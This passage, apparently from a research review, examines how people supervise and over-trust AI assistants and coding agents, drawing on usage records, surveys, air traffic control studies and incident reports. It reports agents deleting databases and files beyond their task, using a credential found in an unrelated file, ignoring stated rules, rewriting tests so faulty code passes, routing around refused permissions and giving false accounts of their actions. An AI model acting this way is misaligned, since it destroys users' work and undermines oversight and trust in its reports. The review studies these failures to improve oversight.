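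The percentages have different denominators, so they cannot be used to rank the three groups by carefulness. Still, the differences between the tasks make the order plausible. The testers faced one prompt after another and could approve each with a click. Rejc's participants had to carry out every instruction by hand, with a correct manual in view. The physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice and then judge its sources, and both steps encourage people to think about whether the advice is right.

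The experiments give conflicting results on whether trust predicts reliance. Rejc found a fairly strong association, while Ranes and colleagues found none. This may be partly because Rejc's participants could stop and consult the manual, while Ranes's aviators were too busy for trust to affect their reliance much. Other research does little to settle the question. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found only one that deliberately introduced AI errors. In that study, people's reliance fell less than their trust ratings did, so a lower rating is weak evidence that someone has started checking the AI's output.

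All of these experiments provide much better evidence about over-trust than about miscommunication. The researchers wrote the tasks and decided in advance what counted as a correct result. Participants were mostly pursuing someone else's goal, so they had few chances to leave out something that seemed too obvious to mention.

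## Usage records, interviews and observation at work

Usage records cover far more people than experiments do, and they show people doing their own work, but they rarely show whether the assistant was right. In interviews and surveys, people explain their reasons, and an observer in a workplace can notice habits that nobody would think to report.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full automatic approval, in which the agent acts without asking permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message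 and the agent's next stop.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer use them to refuse an action, so some of the extra interruptions may replace those refusals.

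Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more human input. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the tool run from the start.

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

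Claude classified these reasons, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions. The log also doesn't record questions that the agent should have asked but didn't. Claude Code's poor results in the HiL-Dynamics tests suggest that an agent can ask more often on hard tasks and still not ask often enough.

Human involvement seems to decline as work gets more complex. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected a human who wasn't there, though a person may have reviewed the result later in a system Anthropic could not see.

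### Skill or inattention?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. About half of command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

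One reading is that people have learned where their attention matters. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, and the user knows better than anyone whether that is what they wanted. They may reasonably let routine steps through once the plan is settled. Few mistakes would be permanent, since only 0.8% of the tool calls in the customer data appeared irreversible.

The 97% may instead mean that people have stopped looking at commands. Anthropic favours this explanation, and its experiment with 1,053 testers also suggests it. The rejected plans don't necessarily show that users were vigilant, because a user may reject a sound plan just to add a detail or try a different approach.

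Counting approvals and interruptions isn't enough to tell whether a user is supervising an agent well. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 20 of 1,000 turns and an experienced user interrupts 90 of the 1,000. The interruption rate is 9% no matter how many of the bad turns the user catches. A user who interrupts 15 of them is supervising well, while one who interrupts only two is catching about as many mistakes as someone who interrupts at random.

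To separate skill from inattention, researchers would need to judge which actions were wrong without relying on whether the user objected. They could then compare how often users stopped wrong actions and right ones, ideally by following the same users on similar tasks as they gained experience.

Anthropic has published part of what this would require. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Manual approval therefore seems to let some damaging actions through in real work as well as in tests. But these percentages cover only flagged sessions, so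 they don't show how common such harm is overall, and nobody counted the harmful actions that people refused. People also chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The records best fit a mixture, in which people attend to what the agent intends to do but much less to the commands that carry it out. This is risky when a misunderstanding appears only in the command, as in the branch incident.

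### When people question an answer

Chat transcripts show whether people question what an assistant tells them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs, each made up of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared publicly, and WildChat, whose contributors agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations recorded. All the conversations date from 2025 or earlier.

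A language model sorted the replies. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?", and "challenging" meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. "Accepting" meant carrying on without doing either. Of the 368,644 replies to answers containing a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer.

Conversations varied widely around this average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. This group included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, compared with 5.2% of those that began with writing. Users challenged an answer 34.6% of the time if they had just challenged the previous one, and 10.1% of the time if they had just accepted it. About three-quarters of this gap remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the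 order of replies within each conversation, so it came mostly from some conversations being more contentious throughout, and much less from one challenge prompting another.

After adjusting for factors such as topic and length, the ratio of checking to accepting was only about 10% higher in replies to answers that expressed uncertainty than in replies to other answers. Readers also often had little to inspect. The researchers' software found appeals to research, reports, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. A small audit suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were false positives, which would still leave about 16 answers with an appeal to authority for every answer with a web address.

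The true rate at which people check answers could be higher or lower than 28.7%. Someone who looks up the answer in a manual and then moves on is counted as accepting it, which makes people look less careful than they are. The data also exclude anyone who takes the answer and leaves, because every pair requires a reply, and this has the opposite effect.

The researchers also did not establish which answers were right, so they could not distinguish over-reliance from sensible acceptance in their figures. In a sample of the model's labels, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

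### What developers say about permission requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

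Respondents said they pay more attention to riskier requests. About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. Time pressure reduces this attention. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

Developers who carefully review the code an AI agent writes do not always check its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace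 in the code.

Developers who knew about the dangers of agents were not more cautious. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard of and how many actions they approved. People who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review the requests they still received less closely.

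Developers mostly step in because of miscommunication and overeagerness. In the same survey, 65% said they intervene when the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changes more than they requested. Only 34% intervene because the agent is about to run a risky or destructive command. Missing context and corrections were also the leading reason for interruptions in the usage records. In the survey, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

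Some of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed described misunderstandings about permission. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The user could not tell whether the new route respected the limits they had meant to set. A refusal can mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this at all", and a "deny" button does not distinguish between them.

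### What people say and what they do

The surveys and usage records overlap on several points:

| Behaviour | What people said | What Claude Code records show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading permission requests | 48% read them carefully; 21% approve by default | Users approve 97% of prompts |
| Giving blanket permission | 22% refuse to and want to be asked each time | 62% of users have skipped permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands |
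| Interrupting | 69% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | Users interrupt in about 5% to 9% of turns |
| Change with experience | 34% have become less careful about requests | Full automatic approval rises from about 20% to over 40% of sessions |

None of these rows contains a direct contradiction. If almost all commands are harmless, a careful reader will approve almost all of them, and someone who interrupts whenever necessary may rarely need to. The respondents also used a variety of agents, and the researchers recruited them through professional contacts, social media and online communities, so they may differ from Claude Code users in general.

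People probably overestimate how carefully they read. Those who say they usually look at a prompt can't report the mistakes they failed to notice. Salerno and colleagues think that more than a third of respondents have become less careful. A better test would be to ask developers how they handle requests and then, with their consent, compare their answers with their logs.

### Regretting a task the agent completed

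Developers generally choose how much their agent may do. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied people with little experience of making that choice. Twenty computer science students each used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks and rated it from 1 to 5 after each one. They worked on a study computer with invented documents.

One task was to draft and send an email to a professor, which OpenClaw did without showing the student the email first. Trust averaged 3.10 on this task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 on the other tasks, and students' wish to approve actions beforehand averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 students raised the lack of a confirmation step as a risk, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call it delegation regret when a person regrets that the agent took a step they would not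 have authorised, even if it did the job well.

Here the agent had arguably followed its instructions. One student acknowledged telling it to send the email, but still thought it should have waited for a review in case they wanted to add or remove something. The student apparently meant "send it once I have seen it". A human assistant might well have understood that, since people often leave such conditions unsaid. In another task, eight students were surprised that the agent saved a schedule as a file when they had expected only an answer.

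Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students reacted to an action that was irreversible and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone would not have had this effect. When the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, the stakes were higher but few students wanted to approve its actions. However, in that task the agent only identified a file, and the student kept the final decision. The email was also rated lowest for success (3.70), so its quality may explain some of the loss of trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the message went to a test account.

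The students' wish for a preview is also weak evidence of how they would use one. They gave their ratings after a single surprising email, so the ratings can't show whether they would still read the preview by the fiftieth email.

### How air traffic controllers learn when to trust a tool

Air traffic controllers have years of practice in deciding when to rely on software. For an ethnography reported in *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) watched controllers at work in two UK operations rooms, observed trainees in simulators, and held discussions with 12 controllers. The controllers' tools included software that warns when aircraft may come too close together, but none of the tools was a conversational assistant.

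One controller said that about 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but that experience had taught them to be cautious in certain situations. Another recalled a tool that flagged so many false conflicts that controllers had to "get good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Procter and Rouncefield describe such trust as having contours. Controllers trust a tool more in some situations than in others, and keep revising which situations those are. This is close to what Lee and See mean by resolution and specificity.

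*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), a later account of the same research, explains how controllers do this. They remember unusual cases in which a tool has misled them or a colleague, use their knowledge of how it works, and compare it with other tools when in doubt. They are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone. They work in regular teams, called watches, whose members exchange tips about the equipment.

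Trust between colleagues varies in a similar way. Controllers may use shortcuts and leave some arrangements implicit with a familiar, experienced colleague. They state their intentions more explicitly and work more formally with a newcomer, relying at first on the training and assessment that qualified that person. In Clark and Brennan's terms, controllers put more effort into grounding when they share less background.

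Someone who uses an assistant every day could learn its weak points in the same way, but would have less evidence. A conflict detector does one job, and radar soon shows whether two aircraft were converging. An assistant can be used for almost any job, may change with an update, and often gives answers that nobody tests. UK controllers also have to control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, so they keep practising the skill they need to judge the software. Most organisations probably have no such rule for people who supervise agents.

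The researchers observed how controllers judge their tools, but did not measure how often those judgments were correct. The 90% figure is one person's impression, and the researchers did not count how many genuine warnings controllers had dismissed as spurious.

### Read-back and how often it fails

Controllers and pilots also check each other through read-back, which can fail in two stages. The pilot may repeat the clearance wrongly (a read-back error), and the controller may then fail to correct the mistake (a hear-back error). Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) point out in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* that nobody then knows whether the pilot only misspoke or is about to do the wrong thing.

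Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, analysed 47 hours of recordings from eight US centres that handle aircraft between airports. Pilots made 27 read-back errors in 3,576 clearances, and controllers missed three of them. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the controllers' miss rate runs from about 2% to 29%. Other studies found higher miss rates:

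| Setting | Source | Read-back errors | Errors the controller missed | Uncorrected errors per 1,000 messages (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between airports | Cardosi | 0.8% | 11% | 0.8 |
| Approach control, early 1990s | Study cited by Cardosi | Under 1% | About half | Under 5 |
| Airport towers, 1990s | Studies reviewed by Chen and colleagues | Up to 1% | 40% | Up to 4 |
| Approach control, later | Study reviewed by Chen and colleagues | 6% | 92% | 55 |

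Chen and colleagues note that the later study, whose results in the last row look alarming, used a different method. The definition of an error is also partly a matter of judgement. In 150 exchanges from Kennedy airport in New York, they found that pilots commonly changed the order of details when reading instructions back. Pilots sometimes left out a detail, such as a turn, and the controller didn't object, perhaps because only one route made sense. A strict analyst might record both a read-back error and a missed correction where the controller had heard an adequate reply.

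In Cardosi's recordings, the error rate rose with the length of the instruction, doubling from 0.7% for clearances with three pieces of information to 1.4% for those with four. Clearances with five or more made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors. Pilots also asked controllers to repeat all or part of a message 51 times, nearly twice as often as they read one back wrongly, so read-back was not the only safeguard.

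Controllers were worse at noticing mismatched call signs. In 29 cases, the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and controllers corrected only 39% of these. A correct instruction can still reach the wrong aircraft, much as an agent can run a correct command on someone else's job.

Pilots probably give fuller read-backs now than they did when Cardosi made these counts. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that full read-backs in approach control rose from 60% in 1996 to more than 82% in 2004.

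Uncorrected errors rarely lead to an incident. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate one runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorisation, for every 163,000 uncorrected errors. This is presumably partly because controllers keep checking that the aircraft follows their instructions. A person who approves a deletion by an AI agent may have no later chance to catch a mistake.

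A controller also has an easier task than someone reading a permission prompt. The controller only has to notice a difference from what they said a few seconds earlier, while the user may have to work out what an unfamiliar command will do. Even so, controllers in most of these studies missed a substantial share of errors. The recordings also can't reveal cases where the pilot repeats every word correctly but misunderstands the instruction.

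## Incident reports

Incident reports describe damage that has already happened, and the reader has to work back from it to the instruction, the action and the check that should have prevented it. They are useful for seeing how a misunderstanding or an unread prompt leads to a loss. Approval logs and cockpit recordings are less useful for this because they mostly cover work in which nothing went badly wrong. Many incident reports are short, angry or incomplete, though, and few were written to distinguish one kind of failure from another.

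### A coded collection of 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Users filed 205 as issues on GitHub, where many software projects track bugs. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US government database of security flaws (11).

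The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents (confirmed harm), 49 as exploits (a demonstrated attack) and 83 as weaknesses (no demonstrated harm). They read 100 reports to define labels for causes and effects. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions. In describing the coding, they don't report how often the agent agreed with them.

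The causes below bear most directly on miscommunication and over-trust. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Cause | Reports | Share of 290 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | 26% | Agent deletes files when asked to archive or rename them |
| Wrong scope | 50 | 17% | Asked to delete only the files it created, agent deletes all the project's code |
| Instruction ignored | 38 | 13% | Agent acknowledges a rule, then breaks it |
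| Instruction lost from a long session | 28 | 10% | Harness shortens the conversation and drops the rule |
| Action auto-approved | 80 | 28% | User has turned off permission prompts |
| Approval request did not show the effect | 31 | 11% | Prompt shows a routine command that runs a script with other code inside |

The "wrong goal" category seems to include more than miscommunication. Deleting files instead of archiving them may well be miscommunication, but the category also covers agents that rewrote a test so that faulty code would pass it, when the user wanted the code fixed. That request seems clear. "Wrong scope" similarly mixes misreadings with overeagerness, which also made the branch incident hard to classify.

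The lost instructions are a kind of miscommunication that the theory of grounding does not really account for. The user states a rule and the agent acknowledges it, so both have good evidence that it was understood. Hours later, the harness condenses the conversation to save space and drops the rule, but the user assumes it still applies. A read-back at the start would not prevent this. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone would not prevent it either, because the rule is no longer in the text the model receives.

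The 80 auto-approved cases show reliance more than trust. Zhong and colleagues explain that people turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session. Someone could do that while fully expecting the agent to make mistakes. The 31 cases of uninformative requests include people who may have read the prompt. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and the prompt displayed a dense shell script along with an option never to be asked about that editing command again. Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how people handle prompts like this one.

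The collection probably misses some misunderstandings, because it excludes reports in which the user explicitly requested the destructive action. Rowe (2026), in *Claude deleted my file*, describes a small loss that is a borderline case. Rowe asked Claude to export a slide deck as a PDF into the folder that held the source file. The export overwrote an existing PDF with the same name, and there was no backup. Rowe blames the request rather than the tool: "I just hadn't thought carefully enough about what I was asking." Rowe hadn't specified what to do if the name was taken, and neither Rowe nor Claude noticed the omission. This is one of the clearest public examples of miscommunication, but a coder could reasonably exclude it because Claude did as it was told.

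### What happened after the mistake

Zhong and colleagues coded the consequences of the 207 incidents and exploits, leaving out unknown values. Where a report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, such as invented test results or nonexistent recovery steps. A user who relied on the agent's messages would therefore have received either no warning or a false account in roughly four out of five of these cases.

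Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, 10% found out later, and 8% never did. The 83% must be too high for agent mistakes in general, since people can't report a loss they haven't noticed. The cases users never noticed are in the collection only because security researchers reported them.

Of the losses with a known outcome, 40% were at least partly permanent (23% fully and 17% partly), 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 31% were easy to reverse. Version control often could not help because 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project folder, which it does not normally track. Zhong and colleagues responded by building a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them.

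The order of events in a single case shows more about which failure mattered than the percentages for the whole collection do. Three cases from 2026 received wide attention, but the quality of the evidence varies greatly between them.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database. About 30 hours later, before anyone knew whether the data was recoverable, the company's founder, Crane, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, another company's product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not operate the agent.

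The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the system that customers do not use. Crane does not quote the instruction. When the agent encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. To delete the volume, it used an API token, which works like a password for software, that it had found in a file unrelated to the task. One request deleted the production data in nine seconds.

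The two companies involved agree about the credential, although press reports contradict one another. Crane explains that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete data. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had the widest access level available. A narrower one existed, but Railway's set-up process did not make it obvious which to pick.

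Several checks failed. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which software uses, deleted volumes immediately without asking for confirmation. A permission prompt in Cursor could have been another check, but Crane does not mention whether one appeared or whether PocketOS had set the agent to run without prompts.

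PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane thought the recent backups had been deleted with the volume, because Railway stored them in the same place. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups off site. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

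First-hand accounts suggest that the deletion resulted from overeagerness and a wrong assumption about which environment the volume belonged to, rather than from a miscommunication. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, instead attributes it to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". In the reply that Crane published, the agent acknowledged that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it should have asked first. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what led to the action, but Abdelwahab also concludes that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Reading back the original task would not have exposed the overeagerness or the wrong assumption, but a question immediately before the deletion might have.

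Over-trust played a part, but PocketOS mostly trusted what surrounded the agent. It relied on written rules to restrain the agent, on safeguards that Cursor advertised, and on a token that nobody had tested for other permissions. Crane replies that vendors recommend exactly this set-up. That is a fair point about who created the expectation of safety, but the expectation was still wrong. The token's broad permissions and the lack of an undo for the deletion were technical faults. A badly written script with the same token could have done the same damage without any AI.

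### The 48,000 files, September 2026

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* attributes the story to a since-deleted Reddit post, in which the affected developer reported that Claude Code had removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. At that average rate, about 470 files a second, a developer who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700 files.

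*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), a later article, reports that the developer's instruction was "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original," but describes the account as unverified. It attributes the deletion to a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder point to another. If the test copy contained a junction leading into the original project, a command to clear a folder in the copy could have followed the link and deleted the real files, though the command might have looked correct on the screen.

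The deletion also destroyed the local history in Git, the version control system that was the obvious safeguard. Git normally keeps that history inside the project folder, so an agent that can delete the project can delete the history too. A copy on a server would have survived, but Cross does not report whether the developer had one or recovered the files.

If this account is accurate, the failure was a technical mistake about where the copy ended, not a miscommunication. The developer stated the one limit that mattered unambiguously, and the agent could have repeated it perfectly and still deleted the files. The case would also involve over-trust if the developer expected an instruction to protect files that the agent had permission to delete. Cross argues that withholding write access gives a stronger guarantee than any wording.

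Alternatively, the agent may have disregarded the instruction, as agents did in 38 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues coded. That would also have left the folders empty. Only a log of the commands, not the surviving press accounts, could show which explanation is correct.

### William Baude's lecture notes, November 2026

William Baude teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago. In early November, he posted that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes during his lunch break, according to *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026), an article in the Polish computer magazine PC Format.

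When someone asked what he had told Claude to do, Baude replied that he had only wanted it to update the page numbers in some old class notes, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026). Cross and others describe the task as renumbering pages. But in its message to Baude, Claude mentioned checking the pages and finding one wrong page reference, which suggests that the numbers referred to pages in another text, such as a textbook. Baude's short description fits both readings, and neither required Claude to delete anything.

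By its own account, Claude deleted the autumn 2026 syllabus and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder, and never edited the notes it was meant to correct. Cross points out that nobody has disclosed which model or interface Baude used. It is therefore unclear whether Claude misread an instruction, the software had a fault or the permissions were too broad. Baude was out of the room, so Claude evidently deleted the files without waiting for his approval.

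Claude reported the loss before Baude discovered it, and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted it to try. This is one of the minority of cases in which the agent recognised the harm. According to the Polish translation of its message, the files could not be restored, but according to the Chinese one, they had not been restored yet, which fits better with Claude's offer to try. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions out of the agent's reach.

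Baude let a wrong action go through, which counts as over-reliance. It is harder to tell whether he trusted Claude too much. Leaving an agent alone with the only copy of a year's work would be reckless, but Dropbox could restore these files, so he was risking a few hours of trouble. His trust may have been reasonable if he had this in mind when he went to lunch, but if he remembered Dropbox only afterwards, he was lucky. The published accounts don't show which was the case. They also give no good evidence of miscommunication, because nobody has published the full instruction.

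None of these three well-known cases is therefore a clear example of a misread instruction. Rowe's overwritten PDF is one, but the loss was too small to make the news. Journalists choose stories by the size of the loss, and large losses tend to require a technical fault as well, such as a token with broad permissions or a history stored beside the files it protects.

### Over-reliance incidents by year

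Ibrahim and colleagues counted over-reliance in a much broader set of incidents. They took 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and had three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) label each one using the same instructions. An incident counted as over-reliance only if all three models agreed that people had relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. One of the researchers then validated the models' ratings.

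From 2015 to 2025, the yearly number of reported incidents involving over-reliance rose as AI spread, and over-reliance remained a sustained share of all reported incidents.

The rising number is therefore poor evidence that people have become less careful. Suppose a hypothetical database receives 100 reports one year and 300 a few years later, and 20% involve over-reliance in both years. The number of over-reliance reports triples from 20 to 60, although their share is unchanged. Reports may increase because more people use AI, more of them know where to report, or newspapers have become more interested.

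Requiring all three models to agree makes the count conservative. If each model detected 90% of true cases and their mistakes were independent, all three would detect only 73% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but false positives would be rare. The models' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however, since two of the three come from the same company and all three read the same text.

The definition is a larger problem. It covers every kind of AI system, so the count is not specific to conversational assistants. It also requires a judgement about whether checking was "adequate", and it is easy to deny that it was once something has gone wrong. PocketOS would be hard to label, because that judgement depends on whether a small company should have tested what its token could do. A short news summary seldom gives a labeller enough information to decide that.

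### Rates, near misses and unreported harm

An incident report records a harm but not how often people did the same thing safely. In the collection by Zhong and colleagues, 97 reports concern Claude Code, 61 Codex and 37 Cursor. These counts are not a sound basis for ranking the products without data on how many people used each one, for how long and on what work. About 70% of the collection came from GitHub, so a product whose users habitually file public bug reports will also appear more often.

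The same gap makes it impossible to say from these reports how dangerous auto-approval is. It contributed to 80 of the 290, or 28%. Treat the other 210 as sessions with prompts switched on, and the relative risk depends entirely on how common auto-approval is:

| Share of all sessions with auto-approval (assumed) | Reports per session, compared with sessions that use prompts |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 7 times as many |
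| 25% | About the same |
| 50% | Less than half as many |

About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission checks, according to Anthropic's records, but that figure covers one product in 2026, while the reports cover 13 harnesses over two years. Some of the 210 reports may also have involved auto-approval that the author did not mention. People may also turn permission prompts off for safer work, which would make turning them off look less dangerous than it is.

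Incident reports contain almost no near misses. When a user reads a prompt, sees that it refers to the server and rejects it, nobody files a report. The reports therefore cover almost only failed checks and can't show how often checks succeed. In Cardosi's recordings, controllers corrected all but three of the read-back errors. Incident reports from the same hours would have included at most those three, and probably none. The 83 weaknesses collected by Zhong and colleagues do not fill this gap, because they are software flaws and not misunderstandings that someone caught in time.

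Harm may go unreported because a user is embarrassed, a company does not want its customers to know, or a lost afternoon does not seem worth writing up. Other harm goes unreported because nobody recognises it. A deleted folder is easier to notice than a plant average that is wrong but plausible. Public reports are therefore likely to overrepresent agents that delete things and underrepresent assistants that give bad answers, even though bad answers may do as much damage in total.

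A company can collect better evidence about its own systems by recording the exact instruction, the permission settings, what the prompt displayed and which mistakes people stopped. Anthropic keeps such records in an internal incident log, the source for the branch deletion and the cancelled cluster job, but outsiders see only the cases it chooses to publish.

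## Tests of ways to improve calibration

Researchers need trials to find out whether the many remedies drawn from incident reports work. They should count both the wrong outputs people accept and the right ones they reject, because a warning that made people reject everything would end over-reliance but make the assistant useless. They should also measure time and satisfaction, since people turn off safeguards that annoy them.

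### Admitting doubt

One of the easiest remedies is to have the assistant say when it is unsure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers traced the gain to less over-reliance on wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could be due to chance. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, add that first-person doubt may also make a task take longer.

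Hedging helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears mostly on the wrong ones. An assistant that hedged every answer would lower acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. The experiment is from 2024, and later records of real conversations are less encouraging. In the chat logs that Biswas and Lin analysed, expressions of uncertainty were associated with only slightly more checking.

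A system can instead mark the doubtful parts of an answer. Passi and colleagues describe two 2023 studies of this. Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted words that the model had rated as unlikely, which more than doubled the accuracy of people researching cars, especially when the model had made a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the same kind of highlighting did not help programmers. Programmers finished faster and produced code that did better on tests when the highlighting marked the parts they would probably need to edit. An unusual variable name can be an unlikely word and still be correct, so low probability may be a poor guide to where a command is wrong.

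### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 participants each answer eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant that was right half the time. They varied whether the assistant's answers included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

| Answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Time spent when it was wrong |
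|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% | 53 s |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 63 s |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 83 s |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 86 s |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources without explanations raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a remedy for over-trust should. But people who saw only sources still accepted 68% of the wrong answers, five percentage points fewer than the right ones.

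Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. If the same rates held for an assistant that is right 900 times in 1,000, adding an explanation would lead people to accept about 59 more right answers and nine more wrong ones. Sources alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A deletion on a shared server easily meets that threshold, but a figure in a first draft probably doesn't. In practice the rates would shift somewhat, because people would learn that this assistant was usually right.

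Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the assistant was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A convincing but misleading citation can have the opposite effect, as seems to have happened with the dermatology physicians Chanda and colleagues tested.

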